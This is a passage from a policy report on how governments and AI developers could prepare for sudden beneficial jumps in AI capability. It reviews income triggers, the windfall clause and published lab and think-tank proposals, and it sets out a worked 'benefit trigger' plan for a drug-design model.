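The economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a trigger for recessions in 2019. The US government would send payments to households once the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, was at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This works reasonably well for a general slump, but it could miss a shock to one group. If a labour force of 100 million included 3 million young people in exposed occupations, and a fifth of them became unemployed within a year, the rate would rise by 0.6 points and the payments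 would start. If half of those 600,000 people instead went back to university or stopped looking for work, the rate would rise by only 0.3 points and the payments would not start.

Ordinary unemployment insurance has a related gap, because it generally covers people who have lost a job, while the evidence so far mostly concerns people who never got one. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring, and reports that long spells without work can now last almost a year.

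A better trigger for AI would track how quickly young people find jobs in each occupation. The data can be timely enough, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, plan to update their main results every month. This trigger might go off for reasons unrelated to AI, as it might well have done in Canada. That hardly matters for income support, because a graduate who can't find work needs money whatever the cause. It matters more for retraining, because a government that wrongly blames AI may steer people away from good careers.

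### The windfall clause

Another proposal would raise money from AI developers. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a set fraction of world output. Signing early should be cheap, because each firm thinks it unlikely that it will ever earn so much.

The share rises in steps, like an income tax. Suppose the clause takes nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, the steps begin at $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A firm with a yearly profit of $2 trillion would owe

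0.01 × $1,080 billion + 0.20 × $800 billion = $170.8 billion.

That is about 8.5% of its profit, or roughly $21 for every person on Earth.

A firm with a profit of $200 billion, enormous by today's standards, would owe only $0.8 billion. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, would owe nothing. The clause is designed for a world in which one company earns a sizable share of the world's income, and it would do very little for workers in an ordinary beneficial jump. A model can also be destabilizing without making its developer rich. If competition drives prices down or somebody publishes the weights, the gains go to users and the developer has no windfall to share.

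### What Anthropic and OpenAI suggest

In October 2025 Anthropic published a set of policy options for governments to study, grouped by how severe the disruption turns out to be.

| Scenario | Main options |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Training grants; tax breaks for firms that keep and retrain staff; fewer corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate disruption | Help for displaced workers, modelled on American aid for people who lose jobs to imports; taxes on computing power or AI output |
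| Fast disruption | National wealth funds with stakes in AI; new or updated value-added taxes; other new sources of revenue |

The order is sensible, since training grants do some good even if AI changes little, and a new tax system would be an overreaction to a small shock. But governments would need to agree on what counts as moderate or fast, which could take a year. They also couldn't set up a wealth fund in a few weeks. A fund meant to help in the fast scenario has to buy its stakes before the jump, while they are still affordable.

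OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a public wealth fund and temporary extra income support. The extra support would start when measures of disruption cross preset levels and phase out as those measures recover. This comes closer to a real trigger, but governments would still have to choose the measures and the levels.

Both companies stand to benefit from some of the proposals, which is a reason for governments to do their own calculations. Faster permits would help the companies build data centres, and promises of future support may make people more willing to accept rapid deployment now. The proposals may still be good, and a tax on computing power would cost the companies a lot of money.

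### Public agencies that can test and buy AI

Governments need people who understand AI systems to do those calculations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for technical expertise throughout government, faster policy processes and better forecasting. It notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology kept advancing.

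Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that public agencies have to change how they work as well as buying AI models, and proposes that every high-impact project start with a plan for new workflows, training and responsibility for mistakes. Agencies would monitor what AI can do and set "if-then" rules in advance, such as requiring an independent review once a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. They would revisit the rules every three or six months. Xavier has not tested this framework, and agencies with few specialists could end up completing the paperwork without understanding the models.

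A trigger would work poorly for hiring those specialists, because an agency that started recruiting on the day of a jump might need a year to build a working team. A trigger makes more sense for what the team does next. For instance, when a model passes a set test, the health service could start a trial that it has already designed and funded.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Much of this is *societal adaptation*, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Restricting a model changes who has the capability, but adaptation is meant to reduce the damage once people have it. The paper groups adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

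"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" groups responses to harmful uses of AI into those that avoid, defend against or remedy the harm. Its examples concern dangers such as election manipulation and cyberterrorism, but the scheme also suits useful systems. Suppose AI makes it almost free to file a lawsuit. A court could avoid some of the extra filings by charging frequent filers more, defend itself with software that sorts the filings, and remedy mistakes by making it easier to reopen cases that overworked judges decided badly.

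The time available to adapt depends on what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the *adaptation buffer*, the period between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widespread. The first system to do something new is usually expensive, and only a few companies can build it. Others catch up as costs fall.

Price trends roughly indicate how long the buffer lasts. Suppose a new model can do a certain legal job for $10,000, and small firms will use it once the price reaches $100. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the average that Roodman and Bye estimated, that drop takes about 22 months. It takes about 13 months at the 75-fold rate they estimated for newly reached levels of performance.

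The buffer helps only people who know it has begun. If a developer uses the model internally for six months before telling anyone, a 13-month buffer shrinks to seven months for everyone else. People also need the capacity to respond, which open-source maintainers lacked when Anthropic reported flaws faster than they could patch them.

### The case that adoption is slow enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that no extraordinary measures are necessary, because AI will spread only as fast as human institutions can adapt. A new capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, the process will take decades in most of the economy, so ordinary courts, regulators and labour markets can adjust as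 they did to electricity.

Much of the 2026 evidence supports them. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees and found that two-thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of those firms had seen productivity gains. American payrolls show no general loss of jobs. Even in software, where AI is most advanced, a 180% rise in activity led to only a 30% rise in releases.

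The same survey can also support the other side. The share of firms using AI rose quickly, from almost none to two-thirds in little more than three years, and firms expect larger gains and moderately fewer jobs over the next three years. The French statistics office, Insee (2026), finds that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the sector's output has risen.

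A more serious problem is that slow adopters are not protected from fast ones. Volunteers who maintain open-source software did not have to adopt AI to receive thousands of AI-generated reports, and arXiv's moderators did not have to adopt it to receive AI-generated submissions. A court that bans AI from its own offices will still receive whatever lawyers write with it. The average speed of adoption is a poor guide to how much AI affects such places, because a few enthusiastic users can fill a queue that everyone shares.

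Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about national employment and productivity, at least for the next few years, which is a good reason not to rush to rebuild the tax system. Their argument is weakest for institutions that must handle every submission they receive. Those institutions need money for extra staff, and the legal power to limit or charge for submissions, before a backlog forms. Narayanan and Kapoor might not object, since they favour making society more resilient over trying to control AI.

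## What should labs and regulators decide before the next beneficial jump?

Institutions need months or years to hire staff or get the legal power to limit submissions, so they have to make most of these decisions before a jump arrives. Four proposals from 2026 on preparing for sudden AI progress mostly address dangers, but parts of each would also help with a beneficial jump.

### What people have already proposed

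Dario Amodei's November essay announced Anthropic's slowdown and also described what a law on frontier AI should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes the five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
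3. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) says that Amodei would block models that reach set capability levels without matching safety and security, rather than cap computing power. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train.

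These principles would help with a beneficial jump mostly by accident. In the drug-design example, an embedded evaluator might be the first outsider to learn that the model exists, and government testers would check whether it can design poisons, but nobody would have to tell the medicines regulator about it. The waiting period would not slow drug design, because it only limits AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic also has proposals for economic disruption, such as wage insurance and a larger safety net. These would help people who lose income, but they would not help a clinic that has too many trials to run.

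Some people want much more restraint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the testing, the evaluators and the power to block models, but would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years, so on that view giving clinics a few months to prepare is a minor matter.

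In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should hold off on most binding rules to avoid overregulating while so much is uncertain. Meanwhile, governments should spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. Developers would report to a government office, but the reporting need not be a heavy burden. An abandoned US rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, pay for more testing and recruit a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies.

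They also want agencies to be able to update definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Much of Winter and Bullock's plan suits a beneficial jump, because experts and reporting channels are useful whether the surprise is good or bad. But they would reserve stronger regulation for an "intolerable risk" to public safety or national security, and the sudden arrival of many promising medicines would not be such a risk. The capacity they want to build is also mainly for understanding AI, so a government could have excellent AI experts and still have too few clinics. Amodei wrote in June that policies for keeping options open "are not enough", though for years little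 else had seemed achievable.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid international progress only after a crisis, so they want governments to draft agreements beforehand. Negotiators had a text on the chemicals known as HFCs ready years before countries agreed to phase them down in 2016. Each government would also gain temporary powers, subject to the courts, to demand data and restrict AI operations when preset triggers were met. Officials would practise using these powers in exercises.

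Rehearsals and powers set up in advance would also help with a beneficial jump, but all the crises in the paper are harms, such as engineered diseases and frozen financial markets. Its case studies also suggest that a beneficial jump would attract less political attention. Lasting reform is most likely when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers equally. A model that gives some patients better medicines and others a longer wait would meet neither condition, so a plan for that case can't rely on a crisis to make politicians act.

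In their review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend tying security measures to capabilities and labour policy to observed effects. They also recommend that governments support research whatever the forecasts, and build systems for helping workers before they are needed. They suggest signals for rethinking plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting such signals trigger a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on the circumstances.

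Trial capacity doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It isn't a security measure, and a government that waits for a queue of trials to form before it trains staff will be too late.

"Pacing" has become a popular word for adjusting the speed of AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains it as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht says nobody knows how to do this in practice. A benefit trigger could offer a way to do it in one narrow case, when a useful model creates more work than an institution can handle.

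### The parts of a benefit trigger

The design below is this report's own. It combines parts of these proposals with practices from medicine and software security, and nobody has tested it. All the numbers are illustrative.

This trigger would measure how much better a model does a particular job, whereas existing triggers mostly measure danger. Each public authority would publish a short list of tasks that could overload it if they suddenly became cheap. A medicines regulator might list "proposing drug candidates", and a court might list "drafting lawsuits". The developer would then compare its model with the best tool already on sale for each task, at the same quality of work.

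The regulator would set the threshold according to how large an increase can be absorbed. In the drug-design example, researchers bring clinics 100 candidates a year, and the clinics have room for 120 trials. If a year of ordinary hiring could raise that to 150, the clinics could cope with a 1.5-fold increase in candidates but not a doubling. The regulator might therefore set the threshold at twice as many candidates for the same money.

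A developer whose model crossed the threshold in internal tests would have to notify a single government office, which would alert the relevant authority. An embedded evaluator would check the test result. After a week the office would publish a short summary of what the model does and when it might be released. Without this summary, a few well-connected companies could hear the news first and profit from it.

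The authority would have 30 days from the notice to respond. If it didn't, the developer could go ahead under the ordinary safety rules. This period should add little delay, because 20 business days is a reasonable time for most safety evaluations anyway.

Only some authorities should be able to restrict access. An authority could qualify if an overload in its sector would harm people who never chose to use the model, such as a patient whose trial starts late or a tenant whose case a judge rushes. A labour ministry would get the notice but could not restrict access, because income support with its own triggers is a better remedy for lost wages. Mathematics has no regulator, so the public summary would be the only measure there. Each authority with this power could restrict access only in its own sector, but safety officials could still block a dangerous model everywhere.

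During a restriction, vetted users would have access, with some places reserved for urgent needs and the rest assigned by lottery. The developer could not sell anyone exclusive use, and a drug company it owned would have to apply like any other. The developer would also keep the weights private, since it could not recall them once released.

Before access began, the authority and the developer would agree on what evidence would justify widening or narrowing it. An independent board would see the results before the developer's executives did, as in a clinical trial. More users would get access if the results were good and the queue was manageable, while a security failure would reduce or stop access.

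The restriction would end 90 days after the notice. The authority could renew it once, for 60 days, if it published an estimate of the losses the delay would cause and named the preparations it would finish in that time. Without these requirements, an authority could keep asking for more time and never prepare.

### The drug-design model, day by day

Day 0 is when the developer's own tests first show that the model proposes candidates ten times faster. The model is still internal.

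| Day | The developer | The medicines regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notifies the government office, suspends talks about exclusive deals and starts testing whether the model can design poisons | Appoints someone to lead the response and asks trial sites how much room they have |
| 7 | Gives the evaluator's check of the tenfold figure to the regulator and opens applications from laboratories | Helps write the public summary and estimates how many more trials researchers will request |
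| 30 | If the safety tests are satisfactory, admits 40 laboratories to a hosted version of the model | Asks for a limited release until day 90 and starts spending a reserve fund for trials |
| 90 | Offers the hosted model to every laboratory that passes its security checks, and keeps the weights private | Lets the restriction end and publishes new rules for trial applications |

On day 7, the regulator would estimate that even a small release could fill the clinics. Suppose the country has 200 laboratories, each producing one candidate every two years, and that each would produce five a year with the model. If 40 laboratories had the model, they would produce 200 candidates a year and the other 160 would produce 80, for a total of 280 candidates for the clinics' 120 places.

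Those candidates would not arrive at once, because chemists have to make the molecules and test them on animals first. If that takes a year, the regulator would have about a year after day 30 to find more places for trials.

By day 90, the chosen laboratories would have used the model for only 60 days, which is too soon for the board to know whether the model's medicines cure anyone. The board could compare how many of their molecules had passed their first laboratory tests with the number from laboratories that had lost the draw. It would also know whether anyone had misused the model and how many trials the laboratories expected to request.

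The regulator could then plan for general access. If all 200 laboratories had the model, they would produce 1,000 candidates a year. If the country had doubled its capacity to 240 trials by then, the regulator could ask each laboratory to rank its five candidates, accept every first choice and give the remaining 40 places to the best of the rest. Most candidates would still be rejected, but the laboratories would reject most of the weak ones themselves.

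Because the clinics would be full either way, delaying the general release from day 30 to day 90 would mean that patients lose only the difference between the best candidates from 40 laboratories and the best from 200, for two months. If the clinics had been half empty, the loss could have been much larger, and the regulator should have let the general release go ahead on day 30.

### Where to speed up and where to hold back

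The regulator should move fastest to expand trial capacity. If an early trial cost $5 million, another 120 trials a year would cost $600 million. If one in twenty of the extra candidates became a medicine, the country would gain six medicines a year for about $100 million each, not counting the cost of later, larger trials.

A legislature could approve this money before any jump and release it in steps. On day 30, the regulator might get $60 million to sign up hospitals and train staff, and the rest only if laboratories confirmed that more candidates were coming. A false alarm would then cost at most $60 million, and some of that would still be useful because trained staff can run other trials. If the legislature debated the money only after the queue formed, patients might wait an extra year or more.

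The developer should hold back anything that would reveal to users the molecules the model rejects as poisonous. A hosted version can show a laboratory the promising candidates and hide the rest. But users might get around this, for example by asking for molecules with the opposite of a safe medicine's properties. If testers could do that easily, even the 40 laboratories should wait, because the delay would be only a few weeks or months and nobody could take back a list of new poisons.

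The end of the restriction on day 90 would not justify publishing the weights, because two months of good behaviour by vetted laboratories is very weak evidence of what strangers would do with a copy they could alter.

The developer and the regulator can both act before any new federal law passes. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need the president's signature. In the meantime, a developer could promise to give notice, a regulator could publish its list of tasks, and states could require notice. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas.

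### Would companies use benefits to excuse risks?

Anthropic's policy already allows benefits to justify some risks, so executives could use a formal finding that a model is ten times better as a strong argument for release. The best protection against this is to assess benefits and safety separately. Crossing a benefit threshold would give the developer new duties but no new permissions, and safety testers would reach their conclusions before seeing the benefit figures.

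Complying with the rules should not protect a company in court. Amodei takes this position on AI safety laws generally, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough alone.

These rules would not stop public pressure. Patients who read on day 7 about a tenfold improvement in drug design would want the model released while testers were still checking whether it could design poisons. The government office could delay the summary until the tests were finished, but that would give insiders three more weeks to profit from what they knew. Neither option is fully adequate, but publishing the summary early seems better, because deals made on inside knowledge are hard to undo and safety officials can withstand public pressure if the law gives them the final decision.

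### Would regulators use it to delay useful products?

Winter and Bullock discuss a similar worry about their own plan, that officials given new powers may imagine reasons to use them. They propose relying mainly on powers that are hard to abuse, such as collecting information, and having elected politicians oversee the agencies. A benefit trigger needs tighter limits because it can also restrict access. If the authority did not respond, that would count as consent, and a restriction could last no more than 150 days. A company could also appeal to a court on the ground that the authority was not doing the preparation it had promised.

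Established professions would still lobby for delay. An authority that listened mainly to lawyers might always conclude that courts were not ready for cheap legal advice. Winter and Bullock also point out that regulations are harder to change than people expect, so a law creating the trigger should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.

These limits apply only to the new power. The US government took Fable 5 offline with an export-control order, and a government could use such an order again to delay a useful model. Ending that risk would also require changing existing laws, such as those on export control.

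### Is usefulness too hard to measure?

The trigger would cover only listed tasks because usefulness in general is probably too hard to measure. The developer would measure its model and the authority would count its own queue, so neither would have to guess about the other's field.

The measurement would often be wrong. AI tools raised coding activity far more than they raised software releases, and drug design could easily show a similar gap. But an error in this measurement matters less than an error in a test for weapons. If nine out of ten notices led to nothing, officials would have wasted some weeks of work and perhaps part of a reserve fund. A notice automatically requires only that someone look at the problem, and people still decide what to do about it, which is also the best reply to Sarma and colleagues' warning against trip wires.

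A list can't include tasks that its writers didn't think of. Some of these would appear in the developer's sales plans. If a company tells investors that its next model will transform accounting, it should tell the tax authority too. But some jumps would surprise even the developer, and users might discover them only after release.

The benefit trigger would also miss effects that don't create a queue, such as how a model changes wages across a country or how much power its owner gains. No simple test can show these effects in advance, so governments would have to rely on slower evidence.

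### Would rivals abroad wait?

Foreign labs probably wouldn't follow the plan, but some parts of it don't depend on their cooperation. Giving notice takes hardly any time, and the first 30 days overlap with safety testing. In medicine, a regulator controls who can run trials in its country, so a candidate treatment designed with a foreign model would join the same queue. The extra trial capacity would be useful wherever the model came from.

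For the wider race with China, Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That may be true of models that a company keeps from being stolen or copied, but slowing American companies doesn't help if a Chinese company reaches the same ability independently.

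These replies are inadequate in fields where nobody controls entry. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that writes excellent lawsuits, American litigants can use it immediately, and restricting American developers would only push their customers to the foreign model. The authority should therefore end a restriction as soon as a comparable model is freely available. Courts would then have to rely on the warning and whatever they had prepared since receiving it.
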